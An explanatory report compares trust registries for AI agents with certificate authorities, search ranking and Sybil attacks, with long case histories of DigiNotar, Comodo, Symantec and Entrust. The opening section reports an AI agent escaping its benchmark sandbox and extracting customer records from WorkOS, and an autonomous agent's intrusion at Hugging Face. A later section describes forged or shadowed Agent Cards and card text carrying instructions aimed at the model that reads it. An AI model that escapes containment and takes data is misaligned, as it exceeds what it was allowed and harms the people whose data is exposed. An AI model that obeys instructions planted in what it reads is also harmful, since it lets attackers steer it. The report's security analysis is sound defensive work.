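# Trust registries for AI agents, compared with certificate authorities, search ranking and Sybil attacks

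## What a trust registry for AI agents does

A trust registry for AI agents is a service that records who is responsible for an AI agent, or how the agent has behaved, so that others can decide whether to deal with it. An AI agent is a language model inside software that runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, uses tools to act, observes the outcome and starts again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from simpler software. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it. Companies, standards bodies and blockchain developers have proposed or launched several registries since 2025, because agents have begun to place orders, book travel and use one another's services with no person on either side who could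 ask who the other party is.

An intrusion at WorkOS, a company that sells login and identity software, illustrates the gap. On 30 October 2026, WorkOS noticed an unusual volume of queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal sales tool. Somebody had extracted records in bulk: names, email addresses and phone numbers of business contacts, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS took the tool off the public internet and published a notice on 2 November. Within the next three days, a security researcher contacted the company. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmark tests when an AI agent escaped its isolated environment, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The researcher provided timestamps and request details, which an outside forensics firm matched to the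 company's logs, and confirmed deleting the data.

CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, an article on the domain industry's plans for agent identity, points out that the owner found WorkOS, not the other way round. The agent had carried nothing to show who was responsible for it, and it is not clear that WorkOS could ever have identified the owner from the logs alone. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had been in a similar position when it detected an intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion, but according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*, it did not know at first that the system was OpenAI's.

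A registry would probably not have kept the agent out of WorkOS. The company's bulletin attributes the access to four gaps in the tool's protection. The tool was reachable from the internet, it accepted a predictable credential meant for local development, it did not limit the rate of requests, and monitoring took five days to detect the first access, on 25 October. A registry entry would have helped to trace the agent only if the researcher's software had attached an identifier to every request it sent. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, provides a way to do this by adding a cryptographic marker to an agent's web traffic. But an agent that has escaped its test environment may well send requests without that marker.

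A better argument for a registry is that a service could turn away any agent without an entry. This doesn't require the stray agent's cooperation, but it does require most legitimate agents to have entries, and Reid and colleagues are pessimistic about that on the open internet. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts. Agents that people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel their owners to get identities for them.

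### Three questions, and who has faced them before

People may trust an agent because they know its principal directly, because a third party vouches for it, or because its past behaviour suggests that it is safe to deal with. A trust registry is for cases where they don't know the principal directly. The relying party is whoever reads the registry's record and acts on it, usually another agent. It may want to know who is behind an agent, how the agent has behaved, and whether the parties vouching for the agent are really separate from one another.

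The web has had ways to check who is behind a name since the 1990s, and many proposals for AI agents borrow its methods. These methods use a pair of very large numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The owner can use the private key to compute a string of characters, called a signature, for a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone changes even one letter of the message, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

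The check cannot establish whose key it is. An impostor can generate a pair of keys in a moment and claim that the public one belongs to a bank. To guard against this, browsers and other software rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a named party, such as a web domain. The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature the software accepts. When a browser opens the bank's site, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser then checks that the certificate names the domain in the address bar and that its chain of signatures leads back to a CA on the browser's list.

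Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards and wants to extend them to agents. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that online shopping did not scale until the browser padlock gave people a reason to trust a stranger's website with a card number. That seems broadly right, though the padlock meant less than many shoppers supposed. It showed that the connection was encrypted and that the site held a valid certificate for its domain, but a fraudster with a look-alike domain could have a padlock too.

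Scoring agents on their past behaviour resembles search ranking. A search engine cannot measure a page's quality directly, so it treats links from other pages as reports on the page's worth and ranks pages accordingly. A reputation score is similarly computed from reports of an agent's past behaviour and is meant to predict its future behaviour. Project NANDA at MIT, for example, is assembling a registry with signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents being scored also supply the reports, so they can inflate the scores, and no operator is responsible for the scores' integrity. The researchers also expect agents with good standing to attract more business and therefore more reports, extending their lead whatever the quality of their work.

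A trust registry also faces the question of whether the agents in it are separate parties, a problem peer-to-peer networks met when they let members rate one another. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain the influence of many. Reid and colleagues, who trace the mechanism to a 2002 paper by John Douceur, give the example of a malicious agent that acquires four identities and has three of them report good dealings with the fourth. A newcomer who looks up the fourth finds what appear to be three satisfied customers.

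Conditions already favor Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities to gain influence. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of close to ninety agents per person. This isn't necessarily fraud, since one person may have good reasons to run ninety agents. But if all ninety endorse the same supplier, a registry would be wrong to count them as ninety independent endorsements.

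A bad record does an agent no harm if its principal can drop the name and return under a new one, so a score is only as reliable as the identity it is attached to. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of blockchain-based schemes, concludes that admission to a network requires verifiable identifiers, credentials and limits on how many identities one party can hold. A verified name without a record still gives the relying party someone to complain to afterwards, which may be enough for small purchases.

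### What the agent protocols leave open

The common protocols that agents use to work together mostly do not establish who each agent is. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects independent agents to each other. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the difference with a restaurant manager's agent, which uses MCP to read the restaurant's inventory system and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for an urgent ingredient. The request may take several turns, for example if the ingredient has run out and the supplier's agent suggests a substitute. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

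Before the restaurant's agent can send a request, it needs information about what the supplier's agent does and how to reach it. A2A provides this through the Agent Card, a small file that an agent's operator can publish at a standard location on its own web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the interfaces and protocol versions it supports, and the security scheme it requires. Because the operator writes the whole card, an operator who wants traffic can list "financial adviser" as a skill whether or not the agent can give sound financial advice. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes this abuse.

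A2A cards can carry a signature, and the first stable version of the protocol, from March 2026, specified how to create and check one. The operator's software puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't matter, and signs the result. The client puts the card into the same form and checks the signature against the operator's public key. The check is weak because the client fetches that key from an address that can be in the signature's own header. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives a worked example in which the address is on the agent's own domain. Anyone who controls a domain can therefore publish a card that passes the check.

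The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presented signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Two weeks later, Ghumare wrote on the same foundation's site: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". Ghumare's description is more accurate. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the holder of the key signed it, but the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind that key.

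That distinction matters because of an attack that security researchers at Palo Alto Networks call shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their requests. A client that checks signatures and knows which key to expect will catch the copy, but an attacker can fool a client that accepts any valid signature by signing the copy with their own key.

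Even a genuine card from the right operator may do harm. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security study of these cards, notes that a correctly signed one may still contain false claims about the agent's abilities, text meant to raise the card's ranking, or instructions aimed at the model that reads it. Such instructions have no close parallel in web certificates, because a browser reads a certificate field by field. A client agent may feed the card's free text to a language model, which can treat a sentence in it as a command.

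One remedy is to have a third party confirm the claims. The supposed financial adviser would then need a credential from a recognised financial authority before clients could find it listed as one. Somebody still has to decide which authorities to recognise, and A2A deliberately leaves that open. It prescribes no global registry, so organisations can use a public catalogue, keep an internal one, or tell their agents where to find particular cards.

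*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a registry that publishes a record for each agent. The record contains a fingerprint of the agent's identity certificate, a reference to a transparency log (a public record that nobody can secretly alter), the entry's current status and a trust level. An agent that needs a translator, for example, sends its request to a resolver, a program that holds copies of these records. The resolver finds agents with the right skill, removes any that are untrusted or whose entries have expired or been withdrawn by the registry, and returns the rest. Because the requesting agent sees only these results, whoever sets the trust levels has a good deal of influence over which agents get work.

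### The families of proposals

Domain-based schemes, such as the Agent Name Service, tie an agent's name to a web domain and a certificate. Blockchain registries, such as ERC-8004, keep identities and feedback on a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to create accounts without registration or identification as a characteristic feature of cryptocurrency systems. This makes it easy to join but hard to establish that two accounts belong to different people. Payment and network companies keep lists of agents that they recognise. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can tell when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Skill stores and tool directories list instructions and services that agents can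 add to themselves. Agents have begun to contribute to these lists too. Research from the UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and in 62% a year later.

It is uncertain how much traffic these registries will carry. The Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organisations support A2A and names live uses, including Huawei's phone assistant, which hands tasks to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups, found as of mid-2026 that firms rarely connected agents deliberately and tightly restricted the ones that dealt with the public. These accounts are compatible, because a phone maker and its app developers already know each other. Agent registries therefore have little track record, especially under attack, whereas certificate authorities, search engines and peer-to-peer networks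 have a long one.

### A yardstick for the cases

To compare failures as different as a forged certificate and a bought ranking, it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. What did the entry vouch for? Relying parties often read more into it, as shoppers did with the padlock.
2. Who could vouch? If relying parties accept any one of a hundred vouchers, the most careless of the hundred sets the standard.
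3. What did a false entry cost the person who made it, in money, effort and risk of punishment?
4. How did the false entry come to light? The voucher may notice, or a victim, or a stranger reading a public log, and some of these take much longer than others.
5. How fast did the withdrawal take effect? Revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate or entry before it expires, helps only once relying parties have heard of it and stopped accepting the entry.
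6. Who could remove a bad voucher, and did they do it?

A signed Agent Card without a registry offers little protection against dishonest signers. The signature shows only that the card hasn't changed since it was signed. Anyone with a domain and a key can sign one, so making a false card takes about an hour's work and the price of a domain name. Nobody has the job of looking for false cards, and a client that finds one has no standard place to report it. The signer can withdraw the key, but a dishonest signer has no reason to. Each client therefore has to exclude bad signers itself, using whatever list of acceptable keys it keeps.

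## DigiNotar, 2011: one certificate authority is broken into

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small certificate authority (CA) in the Netherlands, and used its systems to sign false certificates for some of the web's best-known sites. One of them was used to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browsers accepted DigiNotar's signature on a Google certificate even though DigiNotar did not supply Google's certificates.

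### How a browser checks a certificate

When somebody opens Gmail, the browser checks that the certificate names the right site, that it has not expired and that the server holds the matching private key. The issuing CA's public key comes in its own certificate, often signed by another CA, so the browser then follows the signatures up to a root, a CA whose key came with the browser or the operating system. Finally, the browser may query the issuing CA to check whether it has revoked the certificate.

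If all this succeeds, the padlock appears, but no step tests whether the site's owner ever dealt with the CA. In *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues stress that any CA can sign for any domain. Some rules limit what a CA may issue, but there are no technical limits. They found 116 organisations behind the roots on Microsoft's list, more than a third of them governmental, and 61 behind those on Mozilla's. Including the CAs further down the chains, they estimated that between 200 and 300 organisations, in more than fifty countries, could issue certificates. Even a bank that bought its certificate from the most careful CA could be exposed by carelessness at any of the others.

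### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. Besides website certificates, it issued certificates for legally binding digital signatures and for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's own certificate system. The security company Fox-IT investigated the intrusion and published two reports. The final one, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first entry to 17 June 2011, through DigiNotar's public web servers. The intruder moved from there into the office network and on 1 July reached the part of the network that held the CA servers.

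Those servers stood in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN code and a pair of interlocking doors. These gave little protection against the intruder, who could reach the servers over the network, through tunnels that used the port for ordinary encrypted web traffic, and operate them by remote desktop. The interim report, Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, describes the weaknesses that helped the intruder. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough to find by brute force. The public web servers ran outdated software. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, which could have caught some of the intruder's more common tools.

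The remaining safeguard was that DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module, where a key worked only after an employee had inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN. But once an employee had activated a key, the intruder could use it too. The servers had been automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues inferred that several keys had been active. DigiNotar could not produce records of which keys its staff had activated, or when.

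The intruder's first attempts to sign something, on 2 July, failed. The first false certificate dates from 10 July, 23 days after the intruder first got in. Making more then took almost no effort, and the logs show 124 in one burst on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July. Fox-IT identified 531 in all, under 53 names, among them Google, Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and the Tor anonymity project. The true total is unknown because the logs were on servers the intruder controlled, and somebody had deleted or altered records there. Fox-IT picked out the false certificates largely by their conspicuous names, so one for an ordinary company could have escaped notice.

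### Forty days

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automated test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates issued with the back-office records, and the two didn't match. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates at once, another 129 two days later and 75 more on 27 July. It also hired an outside security firm, and by the end of the month it believed the incident was under control. It did not make the break-in public, and it reported the crime to the police only on 5 September.

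The certificates DigiNotar had revoked did not include one valid for every address under google.com, because DigiNotar had no record of issuing it. To exploit such a certificate, an attacker also has to divert the victims' traffic. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely planted false addresses for Google in the servers that Iranian internet providers used to look up websites. From 4 August, large numbers of people who tried to reach Google arrived at a fraudulent site instead, and most browsers did not warn them. The attacker could collect their passwords, read their stored mail, and use access to that mail to reset their Facebook and Twitter passwords.

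The scale of the attack is known because the victims' browsers performed the last step of the check, which was to query DigiNotar's status server about the Google certificate. The server replied "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. It was working correctly, since under the standard of the time a status server normally replied "good" about any serial number that the CA had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. About 95% of the queries came from Iran, and most of the others that Fox-IT sampled came from proxies and similar relays. The number of people affected is much less certain, since a household or an office may share one address, one person may use several, and older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 sent no queries at all.

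*Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, a summary by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says the eavesdropping lasted two months. The logs support less than four weeks of mass interception, though there were a few hundred queries about other, unidentified certificates from 10 July onwards, some of which may have come from smaller attacks.

On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, known as pinning, which compared a site's certificate with what Google expected. A certificate signed by DigiNotar failed this check. The intruder had also made certificates for Yahoo and Facebook, and an attack using one of those would probably not have triggered such a warning. DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on the evening of 29 August.

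A stranger found what DigiNotar had missed, forty days after the CA first knew it had a problem. DigiNotar had the evidence for most of that time. By 28 July its staff knew that somebody in Iran had checked one of the false certificates, and from 4 August its status server logged many queries about a serial number that matched nothing in its records. Fox-IT's advice to other CAs includes watching for queries about unknown serial numbers.

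### The end of DigiNotar

DigiNotar hired Fox-IT on 30 August. Two days later, on Fox-IT's advice, it changed its status server to reply "revoked" for any certificate not on a list of known good ones. On the night of 2 to 3 September, the Dutch government announced that it no longer trusted the company, and most of the browser makers that still trusted it then stopped. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, had claimed that the breach would have little material impact on the business. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

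Fox-IT never proved that the intruder had made a false government certificate, but it found two serial numbers that it could not explain on the server that issued them. Because the intruder had had full control of that server, clean logs could not rule out a false certificate. All the certificates from the server, including the genuine ones, therefore had to be withdrawn. They secured the systems through which Dutch citizens logged in to public services and registered vehicles and property. According to Asghari and colleagues, DigiNotar's government and business customers had about a week to find and replace tens of thousands of certificates, and officials publicly acknowledged the threat of a "blackout" of government services. The government delayed the withdrawal, and DigiNotar's government certificates stayed valid until 28 September. Most of those that remained were withdrawn on 1 November,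 but the tax administration's were still exempt, under extra security measures.

### Comodo: false certificates through a partner

Five months before DigiNotar's collapse became public, an attacker had obtained false certificates from Comodo, one of the largest CAs, without breaking into Comodo's own systems. A CA is supposed to check applicants before it signs their certificates. For the cheapest certificates, the applicant may only have to answer an email sent to the domain's registered contact address, while more expensive ones require a phone call, a letter or a meeting. Comodo had left some of these checks to partners that acted as registration authorities (RAs). The Agent Name Service, a registry for AI agents, also has an RA.

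On the evening of 15 March 2011, an attacker used a partner's account to order nine certificates, for sites that included Gmail, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla's page for browser add-ons. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) emphasises that the attacker did not compromise Comodo's infrastructure or keys. That was true, but a victim's browser would have accepted Comodo's signature regardless of who had done the checking. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) expressed concern about how much Comodo had trusted registration authorities "whose network security they did not oversee".

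Brian Smith (2011) wrote on a Mozilla mailing list that Comodo could have prevented the incident with little effort by checking for itself that the applicant controlled each domain. It could also have connected to the sites, found that they already had certificates from other CAs, and passed the orders to a human reviewer.

Comodo responded better than DigiNotar once the certificates had been issued. An internal check caught them almost immediately, and Comodo revoked them and alerted Mozilla the next day. It knew that the attacker had received at least one of the nine, but found no sign that anyone had used one against real users. At the end of March, eWeek reported, Comodo's chief technology officer wrote that two more RA accounts had been compromised. Two days later Comodo corrected this, saying that it had blocked one intrusion and that the other case was a partner's login error.

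The same attacker may have been behind both the DigiNotar and Comodo attacks. On a DigiNotar server, Fox-IT found a script containing a Persian phrase that had also appeared in the Comodo case, meaning roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack on its partner. Its evidence was circumstantial, consisting of Iranian internet addresses and a choice of targets that suggested more interest in communications than in money.

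### The weakest-link arithmetic

DigiNotar and Comodo were two failures among a few hundred organisations, which may not sound like many. But one is enough, because any CA can sign for any domain. Suppose that each of *n* CAs fails in a given year with probability *p*. Each gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

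1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this comes to about 63%. With 200 CAs, it is 87%. If each of the 100 CAs were ten times safer, it would be just under 10%. Getting it below 5% would require each CA to fail less than once in about 1,900 years.

The 1% is an illustrative figure, but it isn't far from the rate of reported breaches. Asghari and colleagues list breaches at Verisign in 2010 and at Comodo and DigiNotar in 2011. Three breaches in two years among 200 to 300 organisations is 0.5% to 0.75% a year, not counting any that went unreported. Reuters discovered the Verisign breach only in 2012, in a filing to the US financial regulator.

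The formula also assumes that failures are independent and equally likely. CAs that run the same software or attract the same attacker will tend to fail together. For a given *p*, this makes a year without any failure more likely, but also a year with several. If all hundred always failed together, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be only 1%. If some CAs are much less careful than others but the average stays at 1%, the chance rises slightly above 63%. Not every failure harms somebody, since the attacker still has to divert traffic, and a CA may catch the false certificate first.

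### Why revocation did so little

If some CA is likely to fail in most years, users' security depends heavily on how quickly browsers stop accepting its false certificates. In DigiNotar's case, the status check wrongly reported false certificates as valid. Even a correct check would have given limited protection, because browsers generally accepted a certificate when they got no response.

Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, demonstrated this a few days after the Comodo attack. For *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, he routed browsers through a program that let web traffic pass but returned an error to every revocation query. All of the browsers still opened the page. Internet Explorer and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox dropped the special marking for highly vetted sites, a change so slight that Langley missed it at first. Chrome on Windows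 displayed a small symbol, also used for a minor fault, which he expected most people to ignore.

An attacker who controls a victim's connection, whether in a café or across a national network, can block the revocation check as easily as divert the traffic. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). The check was also slow, taking a median of about 0.3 seconds, and it revealed to the CA which sites people were visiting.

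Browser makers had reasons for this leniency. Hotel and airport networks often block all outside traffic until the guest logs in, but the login page may itself need a certificate check, which a strict browser could not complete. If a large CA's status servers went down for six hours, strict browsers would be unable to open a good part of the encrypted web. The servers were unreliable, and Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* attributes this to slow adoption by browsers. OCSP, the protocol for these queries, became a standard in 1999, but Internet Explorer didn't turn it on by default until 2006 and Firefox until 2008. In the meantime, CAs received few queries and had little reason to invest in the servers.

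Browser makers therefore dealt with serious incidents themselves. Mozilla wrote the serial numbers of Comodo's nine false certificates into Firefox and released the update on 22 March, a week after the attack. It didn't tell the public before then because it feared attackers would block the update too, and it later said this was the wrong decision. Chrome moved to a list of revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers in advance. To defeat this, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. Langley also proposed certificates that last only a few days, so that a CA could "revoke" one by not renewing it.

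The online check, OCSP, is now being phased out. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set out a timetable for the CA to stop answering OCSP queries and publish only revocation lists. When Let's Encrypt first announced the plan, every major root programme except Microsoft's had already stopped requiring OCSP.

### What buyers could not see

Asghari and colleagues argue that customers can't improve security by choosing careful CAs over careless ones, because they can't tell which is which. DigiNotar had passed periodic audits that well-known accounting firms carried out to recognised standards, and its customers could not have known about the weak password.

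The researchers examined about 1.5 million certificates collected in 2010 and list prices from early 2013, and found no race to the bottom among CAs. Many observers had concluded that there must be one, because certificates of the same type are interchangeable and buyers cannot observe security, so the cheapest seller should win and spend as little as possible on protection. Three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, held more than three quarters of the market. Prices for the most thoroughly vetted type of certificate ran from $100 to $1,520, and the expensive brands sold the most. GoDaddy charged about a tenth of the market leaders' price for that type but had only about 5% of sales of that type.

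The researchers think large customers were paying for help with managing thousands of certificates, and for a famous name to point to if anything went wrong. This explanation rests on a handful of conversations with corporate buyers, so it is more tentative than the price data. Neither benefit helps a buyer judge how well a CA guards its keys. Some CAs offered large warranties, but the researchers knew of no case in which one had paid an end user.

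Better information would solve only part of the problem, because even the safest CA's customers depend on the security of every other CA. A CA that spends more on security pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors' customers.

The remaining deterrent is the threat of removal from browsers' lists. Removal put DigiNotar out of business within weeks, but it was much less of a threat to Comodo. The Comodo root behind the nine false certificates had directly signed more than 85,000 others, and CAs under it served another 120,000 domains. If browser makers had removed it, their users would have lost secure access to all those sites. Asghari and colleagues point out that this made a large CA the prudent choice even for a buyer who knew it was no safer, because its certificates were less likely to stop working overnight. When they wrote, no CA of that size had been removed.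 Browser makers have since removed CAs bigger than DigiNotar, including Symantec and Entrust, helped by public certificate logs that let outsiders see what a CA has signed.

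## Symantec, Entrust and the 1.1.1.1 certificates: how browsers came to police the authorities

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates CAs issue. It dates from 2013 and was a response to several failures. MDN's *Certificate Transparency* lists some of these, including DigiNotar, a 2012 incident over a signing certificate from the CA Trustwave, and a Malaysian CA that issued certificates with weak keys.

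### How a transparency log works

The project's website, Certificate Transparency, describes the procedure. The CA first makes a precertificate, which contains everything in the final certificate plus a marker that causes browsers to reject it. The CA sends this precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The CA usually puts the timestamps into the final certificate. A browser that opens the site then checks the timestamps as well as the CA's signature, and many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs. Firefox joined them only in early 2025, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025).

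Because adding an entry can take up to a day, the log first returns a promise to add it. CAs issue certificates within seconds, and the blog Educated Guesswork points out that a wait that long would be an emergency for a live site whose certificate had just expired.

A dishonest log operator could break the promise, delete an entry later, or show one version of the log to a site's owner and another to everyone else. CT makes this detectable with a structure called a Merkle tree. The tree relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

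In a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, the operator computes their fingerprints, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It joins *a* and *b* and computes the fingerprint of the pair, *ab*, then does the same with *c* and *d* to get *cd*. Finally, it joins *ab* and *cd* and computes the fingerprint of that pair, the root, which it signs and publishes.

To check whether certificate C is in the log, someone who holds it needs only two fingerprints from the operator, *d* and *ab*. They compute *c* from the certificate, combine it with *d* to get *cd*, and combine *ab* with *cd*. If the result equals the signed root, C is in the log. The two fingerprints form an inclusion proof, which grows by one fingerprint each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a million certificates needs about 20 and a log of a billion about 30.

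A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose an auditor saved the root, *ab*, when the log held only A and B. The operator now supplies *cd*, and the auditor combines it with *ab*. If the result matches the current root, A and B are still in the log, unchanged. If the operator had altered or removed A, the left half of the tree would have a different fingerprint, and the operator could not find any *cd* that produced the current root.

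An operator who shows different people different versions of the log has to sign a different root for each version. As Laurie explains in a draft of the CT standard, people can detect this, but only if they compare the roots they have received. If the operator signs a timestamp for a certificate that never appears in the log, that timestamp is evidence against the operator.

A log accepts a false certificate as readily as a genuine one, and the false one works from the moment the CA issues it until somebody notices and browsers block it. If browsers had required logging at the time, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to log the false Google certificate, where Google could see it, or have browsers reject it. But usually only the owner of a domain knows which certificates it ordered. Owners can search the logs, for example through crt.sh, a free site that the CA Sectigo maintains, or use a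 monitoring service that alerts them to new certificates for their domains. Browser makers and volunteers also search the logs for signs of carelessness by CAs.

### Symantec: too large to remove quickly

On 14 September 2015, a Symantec CA issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs within four days, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. The precertificate had been logged because Chrome had required logging for extended validation certificates, the most thoroughly vetted type, since January. It came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

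Symantec then disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates for five organisations without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). After a second search, Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla later dated the practice back to April 2009. Sleevi was concerned that Symantec could not establish the extent of the problem even after a warning and an audit. Google told the company to log all its certificates from 1 June 2016, not only the extended validation ones.

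In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to more doubtful certificates. The first count was 127, but by March Google put the number at 30,000 or more, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its infrastructure without proper oversight, much as Comodo had relied on its partners. It had known for some time about security problems at these organisations. Google complained that Symantec had not validated the certificates properly, but did not report that anyone had used one in an attack.

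Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in January 2015. Its certificates accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks, though Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption because it gave the busiest sites the most weight. Google ruled out removing Symantec immediately. Site owners would have had no time to choose another CA, and some needed Symantec because old devices recognised few others. Users who saw many error pages might learn to ignore them. If only one browser acted, users would tend to blame the browser, which gives every browser maker a reason not to go first.

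In March 2017, Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates Chrome would accept from 33 months to nine over six releases. Site owners objected. One complained that Google was hurting innocent bystanders to punish a CA, and a developer asked how anyone could tell when their site would break. The final plan, which Markham (2017) forwarded in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, was simpler and slower. Chrome would stop trusting certificates from before June 2016 in April 2018, and the rest in October 2018. For the older certificates, Google had originally proposed August 2017 and Mozilla December 2017. Google rejected an October date because it gave too little notice, and a December one because many companies avoid changing their systems at the end of the year. The dividing line was June 2016 because Symantec had logged all its certificates since then, so outsiders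 could check the newer ones.

Chrome carried out the plan in stages, and some companies could postpone the change on their own machines until January 2019, according to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018). Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reported that Symantec had arranged to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of building a new system.

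Browsers had dropped DigiNotar within a week of the first public warning. Symantec's old certificates stayed trusted for 21 months after the January 2017 post, and for three years after the first discovery. Browsers acted faster against DigiNotar partly because an attacker was using its certificates against real people. Symantec also got more time because of its size, which Google gave as a reason for the later dates.

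### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock: removal without a break-in

Entrust lost browsers' trust through a long record of smaller failures. In May 2024, Ben Wilson (2024), who manages Mozilla's root store, asked the company for a report on its recent incidents and how it would restore trust. His examples included an older case of 395 certificates that gave a customer's state or province as "NA". Google announced its decision against Entrust on 27 June, before Mozilla had reached one. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024) cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress.

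Mozilla followed on 31 July. Entrust had made commitments after similar incidents in 2020 and then broken them. Wilson wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (2024) that its new commitments were not meaningfully different. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024). That may well be right about the individual errors, since "NA" in an address field is little use to an attacker. The case for removal is that a browser maker can't watch a CA guard its keys, so it has to infer how careful the CA is from what it can see.

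Entrust's customers suffered much less than DigiNotar's. Chrome continued to accept certificates whose earliest log timestamp was no later than 11 November 2024, so a site could use its existing certificate until it expired. Mozilla set its cut-off at 30 November and used the certificate's start date, which the CA writes and could backdate. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* argues that relying on this date is acceptable because the method is for winding down a CA that poses no immediate danger. But some programs that copied Mozilla's list could not handle a partial removal, and developers had to fix bugs in curl, Go and a widely used Python package.

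Entrust was able to stay in the business as a registration authority for another CA, SSL.com, checking applicants on its behalf. Mozilla supported the arrangement because SSL.com itself would confirm control of the domain, issue and revoke the certificates, and take responsibility for any incident.

Chrome next removed Chunghwa Telecom, in Taiwan, and Netlock, in Hungary. Google announced the removals on 30 May 2025 and stopped accepting new certificates from either company after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) described a pattern of compliance failures, unmet commitments and no measurable progress, in almost the same words Google had used about Entrust. It cited no particular incident, so readers who want to check the judgement have to look for evidence in other public records.

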